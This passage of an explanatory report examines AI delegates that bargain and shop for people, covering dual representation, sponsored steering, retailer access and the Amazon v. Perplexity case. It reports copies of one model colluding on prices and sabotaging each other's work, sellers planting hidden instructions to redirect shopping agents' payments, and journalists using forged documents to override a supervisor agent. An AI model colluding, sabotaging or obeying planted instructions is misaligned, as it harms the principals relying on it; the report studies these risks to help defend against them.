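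There is less evidence for remedies that depend on other people. Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu and Sun's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that it would help if firms were more open about their use of AI. Requiring both sides to name their models would go further, but Liang and Xu's results suggest that names are little help in predicting how two models from different providers will perform against each other. A dealer who learned that a buyer had a weak delegate could also bargain harder. It would be safer for a provider to tell only its own customer which model is acting and how well it bargains in tests.

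*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses credentials that would let delegates deal only with others of similar ability. This would protect a buyer with a weak delegate, but it might keep that buyer from getting the best car. A minimum standard would be less restrictive. For example, a marketplace could exclude any delegate that regularly accepts loss-making deals in tests. Liang and Xu's figures suggest that such a rule would exclude the worst models but wouldn't even out the split between two competent ones.

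Another proposal is to provide everyone with a basic delegate, an idea that *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* traces to Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that publicly provided agents could widen access to public services, and points to Taiwan's digital public infrastructure as a precedent. That precedent concerns access to services, so it doesn't show whether public delegates would help people bargain. The paper also distinguishes between having an agent, having a good one and having many. A free public delegate would give everyone an agent, but a wealthy buyer could still pay for a better model or send fifty delegates to look for cars.

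### The older gap between people

Even a weak delegate may get a better deal than its principal would have gotten alone. Suppose a seller who hates haggling would get $12,300 without help, $12,700 with a weak delegate and $13,000 with the best one. The weak delegate gets $300 less than the best, but $400 more than the seller would have gotten alone. Project Deal can't show how often this happens, because nobody in it haggled for themselves. People represented by Haiku did worse than people represented by Opus, but they may have done better than they would have alone.

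Sharp and colleagues cite several workplace studies in which using AI as a tool helped less experienced workers most, but they doubt that the same pattern will hold when agents do the whole job. The Camry experiment also gives reason for doubt, since delegation didn't narrow the spread of results. According to Bronevetsky's notes, delegation reversed, rather than removed, the gender gap seen when people bargained for themselves.

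People who bargain badly also benefit from the custom of splitting the difference. Bronevetsky reports that an even split was the most common result when people haggled over the Camry themselves. A delegate told to win as much as possible may ignore this custom, though language models seem to follow it to some extent. When Liang and Xu made the buyer much less patient than the seller, the buyer should have gotten about 13% of the surplus according to economic theory, but buyers played by the models got 40%.

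Cheap delegates most clearly benefit people who would otherwise not bargain at all. For a customer who has paid the same phone bill for years without asking for a discount, even a mediocre delegate that saves $5 a month is an improvement.

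## Dealing with a counterparty served by the same model or provider

If a few delegates become popular, the same model or company may end up negotiating for both the buyer and the seller of a car, which is called dual representation. Lawyers and estate agents faced this problem long before AI delegates existed, so there are already rules for handling it and some evidence on how much it harms clients.

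### Human agents who act for both sides

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent may not act for the other side of a principal's deal, or take a benefit from a third party in connection with it, unless the principal consents. The agent must first disclose every fact likely to affect the principal's judgement, and the consent must cover a specific transaction or a predictable type of transaction.

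An agent who acts for both sides owes candour to each of them, which is awkward when they have secrets from each other. If the agent knows that the buyer would pay $14,000, telling the seller betrays the buyer, but keeping quiet may fail the seller. One solution is for both principals to agree at the start not to be told each other's limits.

Lawyers face stricter rules. Missouri's rule, the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Conflict of Interest* (1985), requires each client's informed consent, confirmed in writing. Even with consent, a lawyer may not represent several parties to a negotiation if their interests are "fundamentally antagonistic". A lawyer probably couldn't negotiate the price of a car for both buyer and seller, but may help people whose aims mostly agree, such as the founders of a business. According to the official comments, joint representation will almost certainly be inadequate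 if one client wants to hide relevant information from the other.

Rules for real estate agents vary by state. Florida Statutes' *Authorized brokerage relationships; presumption of transaction brokerage; required disclosures* (2025) forbids an agent to represent both sides as a fiduciary, someone who owes a client full loyalty, even if the agent discloses it. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) counted eight states that effectively banned the practice.

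Commissions are one reason for these bans. Suppose the car seller's broker earns a 10% commission but must give half of it to any other broker who brings the buyer. Selling to the broker's own customer for $13,000 earns the broker $1,300, while selling to another broker's customer for $13,800 earns only $690. The broker therefore makes $610 more by selling the car for $800 less. *Determinants of dual agency transactions* (Waller and Li, 2026) identifies commission splits as one of the main influences on whether brokers promote matches within their own firm.

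Studies of property sales disagree about how much sellers lose when one firm employs both agents. *The Impact of Dual Agency* (Gardiner, Heisler and colleagues, 2007) examined about 2,000 home sales before and 2,000 after a 1984 Hawaiian law that made agents disclose this arrangement, called dual agency, in writing. Homes sold through dual agency went for 8.0% less than other homes before the law and 1.4% less after it. These homes also sold about 8% faster in both periods, which some sellers may have wanted. Disclosure may have narrowed the price gap, though other changes in the market could explain part of the narrowing.

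Zillow's *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026) counts only sales in which the same person represented both sides. It estimates that sellers lost about $2,165 per home from 2023 to 2025, well under 1% of a typical American home's price. Zillow runs a listings business, so it has an interest in how agents sell homes. *The Effect of Dual Brokerage on Commercial Real Estate Prices* (Scofield and Xie, 2019) found a larger average discount of 5.83% in American office sales.

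By contrast, Kadiyali, Prince and Simon (2012), in *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate a Cause for Concern?*, found no overall effect of dual agency on price in 10,888 sales on Long Island, and little reason to think a ban would help. But their average combined two opposing effects, one that could hurt sellers and one that could hurt buyers, so there could be losses on both sides even when the average is zero.

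### Four arrangements to keep apart

With AI delegates, "the same AI on both sides" could describe several arrangements, and sometimes more than one applies.

| Arrangement | In the car sale | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | Each side's delegate runs on the same model, with its own instructions | One side can predict how the other's delegate will bargain |
| One provider hosts both delegates | One company stores both mandates | Secrets pass between them, or the company favours one customer |
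| One delegate serves both sides | A single delegate knows both the $12,000 and $14,000 limits | It can choose who gets the surplus |
| Merchants pay the provider | A dealer pays the company behind the buyer's delegate | The delegate steers the buyer to that dealer |

### Two copies of one model

Two copies of a model don't share a memory. The buyer's copy has access only to its own instructions and the messages it receives, so using the same model as the seller doesn't reveal the seller's minimum price.

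A delegate may be able to guess what another copy of its model will do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents running on one model started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name. A dealer, whose own delegate could run on any model, could exploit this by running hundreds of practice negotiations against the model that a private seller uses, to learn when it usually concedes. Different mandates would make the real negotiation less predictable, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its tests.

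Agents that think alike don't always cooperate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tended to choose the same action, which helped in games where matching paid off and hurt in games where the players needed to do different things. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies of a model all betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered their scores. In another test, Anthropic gave three copies conflicting programming tasks on a shared computer, and they sabotaged one another's work. Some later agreed to a truce.

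Copies of the same model can also collude. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct messages, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. A car buyer who contacts several sellers could overpay as a result, though different models might have colluded too. The result doesn't apply well to a single sale, because the buyer's and seller's delegates have no shared profit to protect.

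Researchers have begun to study whether models behave differently when told they are playing against themselves. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses a number-guessing game, and *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) uses a game about contributing to a shared fund. Neither study tests delegates that bargain for real principals, so there is no good evidence yet that one copy of a model would favour another at its principal's expense. An uneven price isn't proof of favouritism, since the seller also did better when GPT-5.2 bargained with itself in Liang and Xu's tests.

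A better test keeps both models and mandates the same and changes only whether the tester tells the seller's delegate that the buyer's delegate is a copy of itself. The tester does so in half of the runs and says nothing about the buyer's delegate in the rest. If prices typically vary by about $300 from run to run, the tester needs about 140 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a $100 difference in the average price.

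### One provider on both sides

A provider that hosts both delegates may hold both sides' price limits, even if the delegates run on different models. A fault in its software could pass one side's limit to the other. Estate agencies share information more openly. Estate agents told Kadiyali and colleagues that agencies often hold meetings where staff describe their listings and what their buyers want, to find matches within the firm.

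The provider may also have an interest in which customer gets the better deal. It could give a subscriber paying $100 a month a stronger model than a free user gets, or write standing rules that favour a dealer who brings in hundreds of sales. If both customers pay flat fees, the provider has the incentive described earlier to make delegates settle early, and here it controls both of them. A patient seller could lose out as a result, even if no private information leaks.

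An auditor can test for leaks by planting false limits. Suppose the seller's floor is $12,000 in half the tests and $13,000 in the rest, with identical listings. The buyer's delegate makes the first offer before the seller's delegate has written anything. If nothing leaks, the average first offer should be the same in both halves. A consistent gap would mean the floor had reached the buyer's delegate through some hidden route.

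An auditor can test whether a provider favours paying customers by giving the buyer a free account and the seller a paid one, running the negotiation many times, then swapping the accounts and repeating the runs. If the price shifts in favour of whichever side has the paid account, the provider is giving that side an advantage, though the test won't show whether it comes from a better model or a rule that favours paying customers.

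### One delegate that knows both secrets

A single delegate with access to both sides' limits can close every deal that would benefit both. It would immediately find that $13,000 suits both the buyer and the seller, and could add the winter tyres without haggling.

A delegate that negotiates for both buyer and seller could betray either of them, even if its goal is to maximise their total surplus. If the seller will accept as little as $12,000 and the buyer will pay up to $14,000, every price in that range creates the same $2,000 surplus, so the goal doesn't tell the delegate what price to choose. The delegate has a reason to choose $13,900 if its provider earns a percentage of the price, or $12,100 if the buyer is a regular customer and the seller will never return.

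A rule to split the difference removes that discretion but encourages both principals to lie. A seller who reports a floor of $13,000 instead of $12,000 raises the midpoint from $13,000 to $13,500. If the buyer also lies by reporting a limit of $12,800, the delegate will find no possible deal.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a way around this, based on an idea Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985. The two sides first negotiate a deal by themselves. A neutral third party then hears their secrets and suggests a better deal, which replaces the first only if both sides accept. Once the price is fixed, a buyer can safely admit to being in a hurry, because the seller can no longer use this to raise the price.

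In the experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes and drafted a new agreement. Of the 75 complete pairs that had reached a deal, 65 accepted the new version. In nine pairs only one person accepted it, and in one pair neither did. Average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for pairs without this help. Fairness ratings rose by a similar amount.

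The model kept the original price in 73 of the 75 proposals. It mostly added details that people had left out, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. Inspire, an earlier system, was less successful. In a study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement reached a better deal. Inspire worked from preferences people had stated before negotiating, and they had to reopen the talks themselves.

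Yang and Nyarko describe the new agreements as leaving at least one side better off and neither worse off. Their evidence is that both sides accepted the agreements, which doesn't prove that they gained. People may also have been happier because of the extra attention, since nobody in the comparison group was interviewed, or because they knew the system aimed to find "win-win" improvements.

The method suits the car sale well. Suppose the two sides agree on $13,000 without the tyres, which are worth $100 to the seller and $400 to the buyer. The shared delegate learns both values and proposes $13,250 with the tyres included. Each side gains $150, and either can keep the original deal by declining. The proposal still reveals a little, since the seller can guess that the tyres are worth at least $250 to the buyer.

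Paliskara and colleagues provide further evidence for a shared representative. They compared one agent serving a whole group with a separate agent for each person, in 77 scenarios where people had to share something. The figures below are from the tests of Claude Opus 5 in which the separate agents could message one another.

| Shared task | What the score measures | One shared agent | Separate agents |
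|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a computing budget among researchers | Value of finished work, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen on time, with displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, which included group food orders and trips, a shared agent honoured one member's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. Separate agents often placed orders before reading each other's messages, and they made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with Claude models.

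But separate agents didn't always do worse. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's agents firmer booking instructions, the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%. A firm could therefore try better common rules before giving up separate representation. The scenarios left room for compromise, and the researchers mostly measured results for the group, so the results don't show how fairly a shared agent would divide the $2,000 between a buyer and a seller.

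To check a shared delegate for bias, an auditor can give it mirror-image cases. If the seller's limit is $12,000 and the buyer's is $14,000, the average price over many runs should be about $13,000, unless the principals have agreed on another rule. The price should not change when the auditor switches which side pays the provider or which side the delegate interviews first.

### A provider paid by merchants

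A delegate can have a conflict of interest even when the other side has no delegate. If a dealer pays the provider for each sale, the provider profits from sending buyers to that dealer, even though its delegate is supposed to find them a cheap car.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) describes ads inside AI answers as an emerging business model, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content. *Ads for Agents* (2026) covers ads that reach a delegate through the outside tools it uses. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it may have a reason to favour advertisers, though this isn't evidence that Muse does so.

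Salvi and colleagues tested how far an assistant could steer people if its provider wanted it to. They secretly marked a random fifth of the e-books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular readers choose one from the catalogue.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
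| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people while hiding that it was doing so | 40.7% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference. When the chatbot hid its purpose, only about 15% of people noticed any bias. All five models in the study were persuasive, but they were following instructions to promote the books, so the experiment shows what a provider could do rather than what providers are doing. It also doesn't show that buyers lost much, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse on average than the others. A dealer, however, might pay for promotion because its cars are overpriced.

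A delegate may be able to steer a buyer without recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines influence through the questions a shopping agent asks. For example, if a sponsor's cars all have heated seats, the delegate could ask whether the buyer gets cold in winter and never ask about fuel costs.

Buyers have a simple defence against some of this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models it tested, though harmful products were an exception. A car buyer could ask for a table of every suitable car, with the full price, the mileage and any payment the provider would receive. But the table won't help if the delegate searched only the sponsors' websites. Running the same request through a delegate from another company is a better check for missing cars.

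Commissions can benefit people by funding delegates they would otherwise go without. Suppose a buyer shopping alone would pay $13,600, and a free delegate finds a similar car for $13,300 at a dealer that pays the delegate's provider a commission. The buyer saves $300, even if a dealer that pays no commission was asking $13,100. The provider could remove most of the conflict of interest by disclosing the commission and showing the buyer the cheaper car.

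### Safeguards

A provider that hosts both sides should store each delegate's data separately and keep each side's secrets from the other, including in logs and in any memory saved for later deals. Filters on outgoing messages, described earlier, can't stop a leak inside the provider's own systems. Separate storage doesn't remove the provider's reasons to favour one customer.

Consent should be specific. Under Missouri's comments on its rules for lawyers, a client's open-ended agreement to future conflicts is ordinarily ineffective because the client is unlikely to have understood the risks. By that standard, a line in a provider's terms of service wouldn't be enough. A provider could notify both people as soon as it finds that it serves them both. The seller's notice might read: "The buyer is also using our service. We keep your limits separate from theirs, and we earn nothing from the sale."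 Each person could then continue, negotiate in person or switch to another delegate. Missouri also requires lawyers to have reasonable procedures for finding conflicts, and a provider that hosts both delegates can easily check for a match.

A disclosure is most useful to people who can act on it. Hawaii's sellers could respond by watching their agent more closely or hiring another one, which may be why prices held up better after the law changed. The readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment had no other adviser to turn to.

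Customers can't run the tests for leaks and favouritism themselves, because each sees only one side of a few deals. An independent auditor needs test accounts on both sides, access to the provider's logs and a list of the payments merchants make to the provider. The auditor should choose the test cases without warning the provider and repeat them when the model or the payment terms change.

People need the right to bring their own delegate. If a marketplace makes everyone use its built-in delegate, the same delegate represents both buyer and seller. But marketplaces sometimes have good reasons to keep outside software away. *Delegation Rights* (2026) discusses Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose agent can shop for users. It treats the dispute as a case where delegation may help customers but create costs and risks for the platform, and argues that the right to use an agent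 should depend on the value it creates, the risks it imposes on others and whether anyone can verify that it operates safely. For example, a marketplace for used cars could admit any delegate that passes a published security test.

Choosing a delegate from a different company than the buyer's keeps the two sides' data and business interests separate, but both companies may still rent the same model. A seller who also wants to avoid negotiating with a copy of their own delegate needs to know which model each side uses.

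## Buying from businesses that use sales and pricing agents

A car dealer still has advantages over a buyer who uses an independent delegate. The buyer negotiates for a car once every few years, while the dealer's sales agent may handle a thousand enquiries a month. The dealer can quote $13,500 to half of those enquirers and $13,900 to the rest, see which price earns more, and use that price the next day. The dealer also runs the website where the two sides meet, decides which cars appear first, and can write listings to appeal to software as well as people.

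The buyer's delegate also has advantages. It can ask twenty dealers for a price without getting tired, and it can leave after an hour of friendly conversation without embarrassment. If each dealer's best price for a given model is equally likely to be anywhere from $13,000 to $14,000, the lowest of *n* quotes averages 13,000 + 1,000/(n + 1) dollars. That is $13,500 for one quote, $13,250 for three and $13,100 for nine, so most of the benefit comes from the first few quotes.

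### A simulated market

Delegates don't always use this advantage. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft built to test AI agents as customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's delegate searched for restaurants, asked them about prices and amenities, received proposals and paid for one.

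The customer's gain from a purchase was

gain = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. The value was twice the average price of the items. For example, a dish that costs $11 on average has a value of $22, so a customer who pays $10 for it at a restaurant with both amenities gains $12. If the restaurant has no live music, the customer loses the $10.

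When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest possible total gain. Results were worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the leading commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant serving the right dish without checking its amenities, so asking questions was useful.

When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found, and those that contacted more didn't get better results.

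The models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. *Magentic Marketplace* reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first. A dealer whose agent offers $13,800 within a second might therefore beat one whose agent offers $13,200 a minute later. Taking the first proposal does little harm when all the options are good, as they were with the ideal search tool. In an ordinary market, a simple but untested remedy is software that blocks any acceptance until the delegate has collected three quotes or an hour has passed.

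### False claims and hidden instructions

Some businesses in the simulated market used their descriptions to try to manipulate the delegates. They invented awards and customer reviews, spread fears about competitors, or included text written to look like instructions from the system that ran the delegate.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the more forceful hidden instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that had planted the instructions. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two open models.

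Newer models have replaced most of these, so the ranking is mainly historical. The attack is still relevant, since hidden instructions were also the most effective pressure in Liu's 2026 tests of open-weight models. A delegate should treat everything on a seller's website as a claim by the seller and never follow instructions it finds there.

### Position, badges and wording

Honest sellers can also influence a delegate's choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES. A delegate saw eight products taken from Amazon listings, such as staplers or fitness watches, arranged in two rows of four, and had to choose one for a typical person. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure the effect of each.

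The table shows how often each model would choose a product that it would otherwise have chosen 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

These figures come from a statistical model that gives each product a score *U*, which rises with good ratings and falls with price. The chance of choosing product *j* is

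e^(Uⱼ) / (e^(U₁) + … + e^(U₈))

For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge adds 1.060 to the score, and price subtracts 1.623 times its natural logarithm. The badge therefore makes up for a price about 1.92 times as high, because 1.623 × ln(1.92) ≈ 1.06. A $4 tube of toothpaste would sell as well at about $7.70 with the badge as at $4 without it. This estimate may not hold for expensive goods. It also comes from delegates that had no instructions about what mattered most to the buyer, and telling them to prioritise price made the badge much less important.

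Position bias was harder to correct. All three models favoured products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the models to ignore position had little effect, and they still showed a bias when given the products as a plain text list.

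Some delegates also missed small savings. When products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose a more expensive one over 63% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so about 9% of the time. The mistake would cost only $4 on a $400 set of tyres, and mistakes were much rarer when the discount was 10%.

Sellers can use AI to exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The rewrite made no clear difference in three-quarters of the tests but produced large gains in the rest. One mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by almost 22 percentage points.

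A seller may have to start again whenever a provider updates its model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Buyers also can't rely on tests of their delegate from before an update.

A more recent test by Visa examined whether delegates choose suitable products. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an important question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. In 54% of the failed trips, the agent still decided to buy something, according to the Chinese news report *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (凤凰网, 2026).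 That is about 23% of all trips, although the test stopped before any real payment.

### When the seller's agent is the weak one

A business that lets an AI set its prices can lose money. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs ran Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes and giving some items away. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

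Later that year, a similar AI-run shop at *The Wall Street Journal* did worse. Journalists persuaded the agent to cut every price to zero and to buy a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Andon Labs added a second agent to supervise the first and stop the giveaways, but a journalist used forged board documents to suspend the supervisor's authority, and everything became free again. The shop ended more than $1,000 in the red.

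In both shops, many customers were trying to trick the agent for fun, so the losses don't show how much ordinary shoppers would get out of such an agent. Sellers can also partly fix the problem. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models, better tools and rules such as checking an item's cost before quoting a price had largely ended the losses at its own shops. A car dealer could use ordinary software to enforce a minimum price, as a private seller can.

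A firm has more to lose from such a weakness than one buyer does, because thousands of customers can copy a trick that works. But the firm also sees every attempt and can fix the fault for all its later negotiations. A buyer who tricks a dealer with forged documents would be committing fraud, but asking the dealer's agent for a discount, or to match a competitor's price, is free and honest.

### Which shops let delegates in

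A delegate can compare prices only at shops that give it access. 凤凰网 reports that Human Forward tested 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands don't let AI assistants complete a purchase. eBay, Kohl's and United Airlines are among the companies that restrict them. The AI assistant Muse once failed to buy windscreen wipers from AutoZone, waited 17 hours, and then suggested that the user order them from Amazon themselves.

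Amazon blocks outside delegates, including Muse, while Walmart admits approved ones within limits the customer sets, according to *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (International Business Times, 2026). *Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (James, 2026) adds that in October Walmart introduced a profile feature for agents and new terms for their use. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify has welcomed Muse.

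Other companies let delegates do only part of the job. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Tapestry, which owns Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout, while the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, takes over the basket.

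Retailers have good reasons to want customers to use their assistants. Wahba reports that users of Sparky, Walmart's assistant, spend 35% more per order than the average Walmart customer. This doesn't prove that Sparky makes them spend more, because people may be more likely to consult an assistant for bigger purchases. But a retailer has little reason to let its assistant mention a cheaper shop.

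Amazon gives different reasons for its ban. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. The security concern is reasonable, but Amazon also has a commercial reason to prefer human shoppers, whether or not that motivated the ban. It sells advertising on its search pages, and ACES suggests that a "Sponsored" label makes delegates less likely to choose a product.

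Delegates completed only 0.4% of online transactions worldwide, according to Adobe figures that 凤凰网 cites, so blocking them may cost a large retailer little for now.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test of such a ban concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose built-in assistant can shop for its user. In an October 2025 letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity was concealing the assistant's activity in Amazon's store. Amazon then sued Perplexity.

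In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts, finding that Amazon would probably win under federal and California hacking laws. The order never took effect because the courts put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order on 4 August.

The decision depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes:

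1. The user asks the assistant to find a product, and the browser on the user's computer opens Amazon's website.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The browser carries them out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The court treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

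Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) points out that the court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in the hacking law and left other kinds of claim open, so the ruling doesn't give every delegate a right to enter every shop. A court might also rule differently on a delegate that visits Amazon from its provider's servers rather than from the user's computer.

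The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin reports that Amazon filed a new version of its complaint eleven days later, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case is now back in the lower court.

In its warning to Muse users, Amazon also says that an unauthorised agent breaches the conditions they agreed to as customers. Someone who sends a delegate anyway could therefore put their own Amazon account at risk.

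### Personalised prices

The price a shop offers a delegate may depend on whom the delegate represents. Suppose a dealer pays $12,000 for each car, and half of its customers would pay up to $14,000 while the other half would pay up to $13,200. If the dealer has to charge everyone the same price, its most profitable choice is $13,200, which earns it $1,200 per customer. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can charge each group its maximum, which raises its average profit to $1,600 per customer and costs the first group $800 more per car.

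Personalised pricing can also let some people buy who would otherwise be priced out. If the second group would pay only $12,500, a dealer with a single price would charge $14,000 and lose them. With personalised prices, it could sell to them too, though they would gain very little if it charged them the full $12,500.

A firm needs information about its customers to do this. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that pricing tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. A delegate that logs in to its principal's account gives the shop a purchase history, though no mouse habits to study. If it mentions a deadline, it gives the shop more useful information, because the deadline suggests how urgently the principal needs to buy.

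The main rules on personalised pricing require businesses to disclose it but don't ban it. Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers before they buy if automated decision-making personalised the price. This doesn't cover prices that change for everyone with demand. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires many businesses to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Neither law requires businesses to disclose how much other people would pay.

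These notices are also meant for human readers. If a delegate reports only the price, its principal learns nothing from the notice, so the mandate should require the delegate to pass on any such notice.

In guidance from March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are as responsible for how their AI agents treat consumers as for how their employees do, even if another company supplied the agent. It has also warned that consumers' own agents could steer them towards choices that suit a business better.

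### Steps for buyers and consumer bodies

Suppose a buyer sends a delegate to find a car from a dealer. Most of the protection comes from what the buyer sets up before the first message:

1. Set the limit in advance, using the price of a real alternative. A dealer's "today only" offer is no reason to raise it.
2. Require at least three written quotes before the delegate accepts anything, and have it list any shops that blocked it. The best price may be at one of those.
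3. Ask for a table of total prices, without badges or claims of popularity.
4. Get one quote without logging in, and compare it with the price for the buyer's own account.
5. Keep payment separate. The delegate that collects quotes doesn't need a card number. If it will also pay, use a payment service with a fixed limit, such as the Wallet that OpenAI announced in November 2026.
6. Before paying, read the final terms on the seller's own checkout page. Check the exact model, the total, the return policy and any subscription or finance agreement that the seller has added.

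A consumer body can detect pricing practices that no single buyer can. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative published an investigation in which 437 volunteers checked grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest price for a product was up to 23% above the lowest. The investigation didn't show that Instacart was using personal data to set prices. Instacart said the differences came from random price tests, which it ended later that month.

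Delegates make this kind of check cheaper. A consumer body could send a hundred delegates to one dealer at once with identical requests, then change one detail at a time, such as the postcode, the account history or a stated deadline. To test the delegates themselves, it could build a mock shop like ACES, shuffle the products, and include one seller that replies first with a bad offer and another that plants false instructions.

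## Making an agreement that binds

Suppose the car seller's delegate and a buyer's delegate settle on $13,200 while both principals are asleep. In the United States and many other countries, the two people probably have a contract. Courts generally judge whether people have agreed by how their words and conduct would look to a reasonable person on the other side, so a contract can form even if neither principal has read the messages. The law is less clear about when a principal can escape a deal that the delegate should never have made.

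### Why the law treats a delegate as a tool

A human broker who sells the car is legally the owner's agent and has actual authority to do what the owner has asked. The broker may also have apparent authority, which depends on what the owner has led the buyer to believe. If the owner tells the buyer "my broker is handling the sale" but privately tells the broker to take no less than $12,000, a buyer who doesn't know about the limit can usually hold the owner to a sale at $11,500. The owner can then claim the loss from the broker.

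Deborah DeMott, who drafted the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that AI agents are not agents in the legal sense. Legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and an agent can be liable for losses, so it needs assets of its own. Software isn't a legal person and owns nothing. DeMott therefore regards it as an instrument that a developer makes and a user deploys, however independently it works. Mik reviews the argument in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) and largely agrees.

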